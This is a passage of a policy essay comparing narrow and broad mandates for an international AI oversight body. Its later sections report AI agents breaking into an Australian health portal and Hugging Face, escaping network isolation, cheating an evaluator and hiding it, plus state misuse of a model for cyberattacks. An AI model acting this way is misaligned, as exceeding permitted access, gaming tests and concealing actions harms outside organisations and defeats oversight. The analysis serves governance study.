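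Trager and colleagues went further the same year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models, somewhat as aviation auditors assess a state's oversight of its airlines. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators meet the international standard, and leave the country to regulate its developers. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

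In a 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposed a similar agency focused on computing power. Domestic regulators would require risk assessments, approvals and reports on how companies use their data centers, and an International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor these national regimes. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to any state without a certified regime.

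The conditional AI safety treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 after reviewing other plans, goes furthest in regulating what happens inside AI developers. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

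So proposals with much the same purpose give outsiders very different access. A body that certifies jurisdictions might never see a model, but it would assess a country's legislation and how well the country staffs its regulator. Auditors under the conditional treaty could ignore most of that legislation but would need to see what is in the data center. The US objection about model secrets therefore applies much more strongly to the treaty, and its objection to foreigners judging American law applies more to certification.

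The chip and import bans also reach well beyond the risks that justify them. In the two-state example, any penalty above 4 would make detected cheating unprofitable. Losing access to advanced chips would be a far larger penalty, and it would hurt a country's hospitals and universities as well as its frontier developers. A heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it could also turn a certification dispute over one laboratory into a trade dispute over a whole economy.

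### Political support in 2026

Governments and scientists called several times for international oversight between September and November 2026. They named many of the dangers cited in the narrow proposals, but did not say in any of these calls that a new body should not address domestic harm.

Finland and Norway led the first, on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". As first published, it carried 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission, with Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the countries represented. It had no signatories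 from the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan or India, though it stayed open for other leaders to sign. The signatories also ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. Like Stauffacher, they tie oversight to access, asking that countries in every region have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

The call's wording leaves most of the institution's scope for later negotiators to decide. It makes "capability thresholds" the trigger but doesn't specify which capabilities count or who would measure them. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing a method for national agencies to use. "Serious risks to safety and security" could include both a domestic fraud wave and an attack on another country.

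The scientists' letter of 13 October is more specific. It has 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, recommends that organizations that build or test cyber-capable models should at first "air gap" them, or cut them off from outside networks. An international body would then standardize safer ways of giving models internet access, and would record and track containment failures. Developers would have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

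Of the political texts, this one proposes the narrowest body by type of risk, although "cyber-capable" may describe nearly every frontier model, since a model that writes good software can usually find flaws in software too. The body's registry would also include harm that never leaves a country. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an American developer's system attacked a company based in New York. A mandate limited to harm in another country would miss that incident, even though the same failure could just as easily have hit a foreign company. Domestic escapes are therefore some of the best evidence available to a body concerned with cross-border risk. Drafters who want a narrow mandate should limit it by the kind of failure rather than the victim's location.

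The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), from Macron's meeting of governments and companies on 9 November, names the risks of loss of control and of misuse in the cyber domain and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". National authorities would set or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance. Yet the commitments also cover development, since companies promise to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use.

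Official copies of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, and the Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three are probably new endorsers, because the Canadian page describes the list as open. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which matters more for scope than the longer list of states.

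The American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

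Britain hopes to make more progress through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. In his UN speech of 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham recalled that the G20 had used small working groups in the 2008 financial crisis to agree principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026). He promised to seek global principles and standards for AI in the same way. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 compact on AI, with principles including control, transparency, independent verification of development and maximizing the benefits. He did not think the world could wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 (Reuters report carried by Head Topics, *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*).

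"Independent verification of development" could be the most intrusive proposal in any of these plans, because development happens within a source state and mostly within a company. But Burnham has not said who would verify or for which risks, and maximizing benefits could cover almost any economic policy. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reported that few people knew what form the compact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval.

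A narrow mandate is supposed to make agreement easier, since governments that disagree about speech, privacy and industrial policy can still agree that nobody should lose control of a dangerous system. The 2026 record only partly supports this. The United States and China agreed to a limited channel for incidents, but neither signed the voluntary text in Paris, despite its narrow list of risks. On 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Washington lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. This is a small sign that it objects to some outside access less than its speeches suggest, but the change was for one ally's institute, not an international body.

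### The list of extreme risks is contested

A mandate limited to a few dangers has to list them, and the lists from 2026 overlap most clearly on cyberattacks but don't match. Stauffacher includes military harm, which the Paris declaration doesn't single out, while the declaration adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which his list doesn't mention. The scientists' letter deals with containment failures in cyber-capable models and doesn't cover biology.

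Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. CNA reports his view that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Even if he is right, the case for a body that tracks containment failures is just as strong, because a badly built test environment can still let a model into an outside hospital's computer systems. His view is a bigger problem for a treaty that covers only catastrophes, because a government that shared it could sign the treaty and then argue that nothing in its laboratories qualified.

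Countries that import AI may want the mandate to cover other cross-border risks, and Stauffacher describes two. When strikes hit data centers in the Gulf in June 2026, the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no part in the conflict. Countries that depend partly on call centers, transcription and junior software work could also lose those jobs to foreign models. Neither risk fits easily under his binding core.

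The economic argument can exclude job losses, because economists distinguish harm that reaches others through prices from harm that reaches them directly. If a foreign model does transcription more cheaply, transcribers lose but their customers gain, so the source state's indifference to the transcribers doesn't by itself cause an overall loss. An attack on a hospital harms people directly, with no such gain to customers. Most economists accept this distinction, at least where markets work well, but it concerns efficiency, not fairness. A government facing mass unemployment may reasonably want an international forum for that too, and a body with nearly universal membership would include many such governments.

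A treaty could fix the list of risks and require every party's consent to change it. That would reassure the United States that the mandate wouldn't drift, but it would also lock in a 2026 judgment about a technology that surprised most people that year. If an expert panel could add risks by itself, the mandate would keep up with the technology, but governments would be signing a treaty without knowing what it would cover. Alternatively, experts could propose additions, states could accept them by a large majority, and any state could opt out. But the opt-out would weaken the list where it matters most, because a state could opt out of an addition covering a risk that its own developers create.

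### A threshold reaches into domestic development

Stauffacher argues that a narrow core doesn't meaningfully constrain anyone's development, since it rules out only outcomes that would endanger everyone. Once the treaty has a threshold, this is hard to maintain for countries that build frontier models. Checking whether a training run has passed 10²⁶ operations requires knowing how many chips a company used and for how long. Checking for dangerous capabilities requires testing the model, preferably before release. This information is held in the country where the model is developed, and companies often treat it as a trade secret. A country with developers therefore has to allow questions about its data centers, while one without them gives up almost nothing by accepting the same terms.

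Oversight is also likely to become more intrusive. As developers use computing power more efficiently, a dangerous model will need less of it. The body must then either lower its computing threshold, which would bring in more companies, or rely more on capability tests, which require closer access. Stauffacher notes that capable models are moving onto smaller, scattered devices, which weakens oversight based on a few large data centers. A body that counted chips successfully in 2027 might later have to search for models at undeclared sites.

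A mandate limited to cross-border risks would still reach less far than a broad one. A high threshold might limit it to a dozen developers in a handful of countries. The body could see much of what those companies do and still have no say over policing, schools, online speech or the thousands of firms that build products on smaller models. States could also do most of the counting themselves and declare the results, with outside checks only where a declaration looked wrong. Even that would be a considerable concession for the United States, which has many of the developers, but a smaller one than accepting a general right to review American AI policy.

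The boundary is harder to draw inside the regulator's office, where one official may handle both containment tests and discrimination complaints under the same statute and budget. A reviewer who finds the office understaffed has found a weakness that affects both, but can report only on the containment tests. Supporters of a narrow mandate see that restraint as the purpose of the limit. A citizen whose complaint sits unread in the same office may find it strange that the review stops there.

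## The case for a mandate that also covers harm within states

People are more likely to be harmed by AI used in hiring or in a benefits office than by a model that has escaped its developer's control. Supporters of a broad mandate therefore argue that a body confined to extreme cross-border risks would leave out most of the harm that AI already does.

### What the Security Council did not discuss

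In an October 2026 article in IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff criticized the Security Council's September meeting on AI. Apart from member states' representatives, the speakers were technology executives and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. No women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society.

The meeting didn't cover AI's effects on work and society, which, according to the article, could be as serious as losing control of AI agents. The article lists discrimination by algorithms, unequal access to computing power and capital, the loss of human skills and judgment, online violence against women, and damage to young people's mental health. The Council's mandate, which covers peace and security, was part of the reason for the omission, and many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

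An article in IPS Journal blames much of the inequality on decades of globalization that favored capital over labor, and on the American withdrawal from a 15 percent global minimum tax on companies. If that is right, testing models will do little to reduce inequality. Yet the article mostly proposes a stronger version of the institution that Finland and Norway called for, with mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and evaluations that also consider AI's effects on people. An independent technical body would support this institution, as one supports the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Under the convention, members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so a single objector can't block it, and they accept different national laws that achieve comparable results.

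A body like that could review how a country handles job losses, but it would need labor economists more than model testers. It is also unclear whom governments would send. Few have an AI ministry, and the article concedes that those ministries can't investigate or punish companies.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, take a similar view. Their statement *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* lists three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. Its complaints include commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance, and data centers that drain water in places with drought. The Elders write that "AI safety must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact." They call for national regulation and a more inclusive global dialogue, but do not propose a body that would review what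 governments do at home.

Bengio signed both the Elders' statement and the scientists' letter on containment failures, so the same person can want a narrow registry and a broad debate. Neither the Elders' statement nor the IPS article measures domestic harm against the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to do. Supporters of a broad mandate have to show only that an international body would reduce domestic harm, not that this harm outweighs the risk of a catastrophe. They give three reasons, which call for quite different bodies.

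### Three reasons, three mandates

#### Human rights are already an international matter

Under the 1923 opinion on the Tunis and Morocco decrees, a state that has made a treaty on a subject can no longer call it purely domestic. Most states, more than 170 including the United States, are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and prohibits discrimination. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A government that uses a biased model to sort welfare claims may be breaking the Covenant even if all the harm occurs within its borders.

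The case for covering harm within states supports a regular review of governments that includes any AI system affecting people's rights. Limiting the review to systems above a computing threshold would make no sense, because a crude scoring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. Reviewers would need access to laws, court cases and complaints, but seldom to a model's weights.

The human rights argument is weaker as a case for a new AI body. Human rights institutions already have the jurisdiction, and governments could give them more technical staff instead. A state also owes its duties under the Covenant mainly to people within its territory and jurisdiction. A review of Kenya would therefore cover what Kenya's government does and permits, but little of what a developer in California does.

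#### Many states cannot regulate foreign developers

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, he argues that most governments chiefly need accountability at the point of deployment, when they may know little about how a foreign company built a system and have little influence over it. He gives the example of cancer detection algorithms, trained on data from rich countries, that misdiagnose patients across the Global South. He also cites AI in European border and asylum systems, which could help send people back to persecution.

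The asylum case belongs under human rights, since European governments have the means to regulate these systems. The cancer case is about capacity, and it is hard to classify as either domestic or cross-border harm. The developer and the patient are in different countries, so the developer's government has little reason to take the harm into account. But the hospital chose to buy the software, and its own government could have stopped the sale if it had known about the fault.

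Suppose that testing a diagnostic model on a sufficiently varied group of patients costs 10 and prevents harm worth 2 in each of twenty importing countries (these figures are invented). No country will spend 10 on its own to save 2, but if all twenty split the cost, each pays 0.5 to save 2, for a combined net gain of 30.

The capacity argument supports a shared testing service with the right to ask developers for documentation. It would cover widely used systems, many of them well below the frontier. The service wouldn't have to judge any government's legislation, although a government that received a bad result would still need some way to act on it.

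#### States without frontier developers want access

Many governments worry more about lacking access to AI than about how it will affect their people. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China proposed a resolution in 2024 because the technology gap between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

Access to AI requires money, training, computing power and open models. A development bank could supply most of this without reviewing safeguards. A safety mandate includes access mainly as an incentive for states to join, as in the ICT4Peace proposal. A state that joins to get a regional computing center may not want the same body to examine how its police use facial recognition.

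### The UN vote of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution's formal subject was support for the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but the main theme at the vote was access.

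The Russian draft resolution's thirteen points confirm the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI and stress technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, emphasized concern about a few companies and states monopolizing the technology. Another clause, quoted in Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The draft therefore touches on domestic conduct, but the published accounts mention no procedure for reviewing that conduct.

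The draft excludes military uses, which leaves out the first of the Elders' three areas. The exclusion suits Russia, which joined the United States in voting against a 2025 resolution on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Sources differ on the abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, gives 47, while the Russian mission gave 42. The UN would normally be the better authority, but EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions in a trade vote by the same committee, so the number may be a slip. (It dates the vote to 25 November, the date of the release. Russian state media had the result while it was still the 24th in New York.)

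Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China were among those in favor, as Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists them. EconoTimes gives the reasons that several delegations offered:

| State or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The text favored particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Objected | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process too early |
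| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | In favor | But wanted respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue |
| Cuba | Supportive | Developing countries need a role in making AI and its rules |

Chumakov gave a less flattering explanation, saying that some states opposed including development aid and the concern about monopoly in the text. Both accounts may be true, but some evidence supports the procedural one. In February, the General Assembly had appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Newsday. The American delegate then called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial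 Intelligence Panel*). Nearly all of the 57 states that voted no in November had not opposed the panel itself nine months earlier.

Norway, which with Finland had led the September call for an institution to oversee frontier AI, voted against the Russian draft. So a government can want strong international oversight and still reject a text on access, at least one drafted by Russia. The 79 votes were a majority of those cast for or against, but only about 41 percent of the UN's members. A vote for a nonbinding text commits a state to very little, so it doesn't show which of those states would sign a treaty with inspections. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

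### China's position

China supports a central role for the UN and more access for developing countries. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety at the Security Council in September. Fu said that the opposing approach would help certain major powers preserve their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China published a "Xiong'an Vision" in October that favors UN-centered regulation and open-source cooperation with developing countries.

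In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported risk-based testing and assessment of AI, and discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. It also insisted on respect for national sovereignty, asked AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. These principles allow a government a great deal of control over foreign AI on its territory, and give an international body little basis for criticizing how that government uses AI itself.

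In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Chinese officials said it would promote practical cooperation on innovation, help developing countries close the AI divide, and coordinate national strategies, rules and standards. The proposal fits the access argument well and the capacity argument in part. Its announced purposes did not include inspecting laboratories or reviewing members' human rights. A "broad" mandate in China's sense covers many subjects but intervenes little in domestic policy.

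### The Universal Periodic Review

The best-known international review of how states act within their own borders is the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council began in 2008. It covers every UN member about every four and a half years, whether or not that state's conduct affects anyone abroad. The Council assesses each state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties the state has joined, its voluntary commitments and, where it applies, humanitarian law.

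1. The government submits a report. The UN human rights office adds a compilation of UN findings and a summary of submissions from civil society and others.
2. Other states question the government and make recommendations in a session of three and a half hours. Any UN member may speak.
3. Three states, drawn by lot, help prepare a report of the session.
4. The government announces which recommendations it supports and "notes" the rest. The Council then adopts the outcome, and the next review looks at what the state has done since.

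The process involves no inspection visits and no penalty for a government that ignores a recommendation it accepted. A state could use it to ask another state about a biased welfare algorithm without any new mandate.

The known effects are modest but worth taking seriously. UPR Info, a Geneva organization that follows the reviews, reported in 2014 that states had at least partly acted on about 48 percent of recommendations by the middle of the cycle. The review did not necessarily cause this action, since many recommendations ask a government to continue what it is already doing, and governments would have acted on some of the others anyway. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in a 2018 study that states criticize their strategic partners less harshly but are more likely to accept criticism from them. On AI, a US ally that was willing to raise a problem might therefore have more influence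 on the US government than an expert secretariat would.

Participation in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights has also weakened. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but took part that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025. China took part in January 2024, but so many states wanted to speak that each had 45 seconds, for topics ranging from Xinjiang to poverty reduction.

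### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers AI systems throughout their life cycle where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require harm to cross a border, and it sets no threshold for computing power.

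The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, together with the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. It could do so partly because the negotiators had limited the obligations:

- Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures".
- National defense is outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
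- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The exception for testing would affect the hospital in the second country. A test that lets a model get into patients' records could clearly interfere with the patients' rights, but the developer may not have known beforehand that this could happen. A government that relied on the developer's assessment could treat the test as exempt until the model escaped.

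Each party to the treaty must set up independent oversight at home and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, then periodically. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it can't inspect a developer. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It has been put into practice too little to judge whether it changes how governments behave. Oweke places it in a patchwork of arrangements that are variously limited in scope, exclusive or unenforced.

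It does show that governments can agree on a broad subject when the duties are light and flexible. The American signature is some evidence that a source state objects more to demanding duties than to a broad subject. But the United States committed itself to little by signing without ratifying, and the current administration's views are very different.

### The price of breadth

A broad mandate raises disputes about values that a narrow one can mostly avoid. The Elders want action on political disinformation. China opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, and the United States says it will resist foreign "censorship". Delegates could agree on a clause about harmful content and then spend years arguing over whether it condemns government propaganda or protects government censorship. Human rights treaties provide some common standards, but states have not all joined the same ones.

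Staffing is a simpler problem. Suppose a body has a hundred reviewers and must review 193 countries every four and a half years. It would complete about 43 reviews a year and could give each country a little over two person-years of work, to cover schools, courts, hiring, policing and pathogen screening. If the same hundred people watched a dozen frontier developers instead, each developer would have about eight reviewers. The broad body could set priorities, but governments would then fight over them.

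Supporters of a narrow mandate worry most that a broad one may keep the main source states out. The United States has already rejected the UN's panel as overreach and stayed away from its human rights review. Without the United States, a body might produce good reports on discrimination in eighty countries but have no access to the laboratories where many of the most capable models are made. But the United States didn't sign the much narrower Paris declaration either, so cutting domestic harm from the mandate may not be enough to bring it in under this administration.

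Supporters of a broad mandate can reply that even Stauffacher doubts that countries without frontier developers would sign a treaty that covers only risk. Whether their refusal would matter depends on the kind of body. The United States and China could run a treaty on containment tests with a few other source states and without the rest. They would need wider support if the body belonged to the UN, if developers could move to countries outside the treaty, or if enforcement relied on closing markets to unsafe models.

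Even then, countries may offer that support in exchange for access to technology rather than a review of domestic harm. The draft that Brazil, India and Egypt voted for in November emphasized technology transfer and digital sovereignty, and a government that values digital sovereignty may not want foreigners to examine its welfare algorithms.

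## Which frontier AI risks reach other states

A mandate limited to cross-border risks makes sense only if those risks exist, matter and can be told apart from domestic ones. Frontier AI can affect another country through five channels:

1. A system acts on targets abroad.
2. People abroad misuse a model, or run their own copy of its published weights.
3. Humans lose control of a system.
4. Weak rules in one state draw developers there, or press other states to weaken their own rules.
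5. A decision in the source state cuts off users elsewhere.

There is a well-documented case from 2026 of a system acting abroad, and another of a government cutting off foreign users, but the idea that weak rules spread is still mostly theory.

### A system acts on targets abroad

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental agent an ordinary research question about government spending on skin-condition medicines in Victoria, Australia. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI used the agent for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The risk originated in the United States and affected Australia. Cyprus Mail's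 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November show who knew what and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- **19 June** (18 June in the United States): the agent breaks into the portal.
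- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** staff find the email in a daily sweep. They confirm the flaw four days later.
- **About 19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it, nine days after the email.

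Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days nobody seems to have known about the break-in, and for at least 29 OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. A duty to report promptly would have removed most of those 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, which would have required better monitoring inside the company, or the nine days that Australian officials took to tell the prime minister's office. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently choose whether to tell a government, and said they would welcome a law that required it.

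Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from the government's rapid review. One is to consider a deadline for reporting such incidents. The review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, Biometric Update reports. Outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached that finding because the government has not published the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. He called the direct implications "minor" in November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

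The breach is strong evidence that a system can attack a foreign target without being told to, but weak evidence of serious damage. It would probably fall short of "significant" harm in the International Law Commission's sense. That was partly luck, because the agent was looking for statistics and the portal held them. It also reflected the target, a dated portal that was separate from Medicare's main systems and would have been easier to hack than most. Anthropic has also reported that its systems reached outside organizations' computers during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access.

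### People abroad misuse a model

The developer, the user and the victims of AI misuse can be in three different countries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations around the world, and had got into a few of them. The developer's home state was not the attacker, and most of the victims were in other countries. Outsiders had little means of checking the company's report. Because Anthropic ran the model on its own service, it could see the attackers' accounts and close them. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can cut off its users this way or recall the weights.

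Of the frontier AI risks that cross borders, cyberattacks have the strongest evidence. In October 2026 security researchers from several countries used AI to find critical flaws in a popular programming language, and Australia took several government websites offline to patch them. An attacker with the same tools could have found the same flaws, and websites in many countries use the language. Cyber Daily reports that security agencies have warned that AI is shrinking the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said this time had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. He gave the figure at a press conference, and its basis is unclear.

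Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone before any crime or reportable incident occurs. If he is right, that is another reason not to rely on an incident trigger.

The evidence is weaker for biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices working in a real laboratory attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Some could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the others completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. This is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists.

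The trial can't rule out a smaller effect, however. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also didn't test models released since or trained biologists, who worry many experts more than novices do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices. Failing to exclude such help is weak evidence that it exists, and developers have reasons to be cautious in public. On this evidence, a drafter who lists biological misuse does so as a precaution against a plausible danger that has not been demonstrated.

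Misuse is also hard to sort into domestic and foreign. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page lists an alleged AI-enhanced phishing campaign in which scammers posed as Australian government services to target people on welfare. This was a domestic crime if the scammers were in Australia and a cross-border one if they were abroad, though the model and the victims might be the same in either case. An international body that had to establish where the scammers were before it could look at the case might never be able to look at it.

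### Humans lose control of a system

The UN's scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition concerns why a system does damage, regardless of where the damage occurs, so it overlaps with the Medicare case.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the larger incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according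 to the brief. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, counted about 700 agents in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Hugging Face therefore went public before OpenAI knew it had caused the attack. In the Medicare case the order was reversed, and the victim learned of the break-in from an email.

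Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) identifies both companies as American, so the source state and the affected state were the same. But the agents went where they thought they would find the answers to their test, and a month earlier another OpenAI agent had gone to Australia for much the same reason.

Experts disagree about how to interpret the July incidents. Yann LeCun's view that they were engineering failures has considerable support. The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". Competent engineers know how to fix all of these. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls it the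 "default interpretation" that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity.

But the panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Ordinary errors become rarer as systems get more competent, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal becomes more dangerous because it gets better at planning and hiding. LeCun and the panel may agree about most of what went wrong in July and still disagree about whether tighter test environments will contain more capable agents. The next year or two should help settle this. If companies tighten their test environments and the break-outs stop even as agents improve, LeCun's reading will be much more plausible. Continued break-outs from well-built environments would count heavily against it.

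Neither of the two main scientific assessments claims that a severe loss of control is likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before the summer's incidents, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The panel gives no estimate of probability or timing, and does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. An earlier report by the panel warned that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

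The panel is also cautious about cross-border risk, writing that a local failure "could" spread across borders and that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into the considerably stronger claim that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a corporate matter. The panel also observes, more usefully for people designing an institution, that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a reason to pool reports even if each incident stays within one country.

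### Weak rules in one state affect others

Developers can already choose between different rules. Fusco compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and found that their preventive rules differ in scope, legal force and enforcement. Within the United States, the federal process is voluntary, but California law imposes binding duties.

Jurisdictions can have different AI rules without racing to weaken them, and there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving to escape a safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, one of the few places with binding rules. Talent, capital and data centers probably matter more to them than the cost of filing a safety report.

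Australia shows some of this pressure. The rapid review asked the government to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches, but also to encourage frontier companies to do research and training there. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* observes that the threat of prison could deter executives from approving Australian data centers. The US government has also criticized Australian technology rules, including the ban on social media for children under 16. Despite any pressure it felt, Australia moved toward stricter rules in November, when it announced a safety regulator, independent testing and "significant penalties". The legislation is not due until 2027, however, and a bill weaker than the announcement would be easy to miss.

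The companies' support for mandatory reporting is also evidence against a race to the bottom, but it is weak evidence because reporting demands little of them. Their response to a rule that delayed a major model by six months would be a better test. The pressure on source states may also come more from rivalry with other states than from companies relocating, as Trump's talk of a race with China suggests. The effect of rivalry is hard to measure, because a government that wants fewer rules will cite a rival whether or not the rival influenced it.

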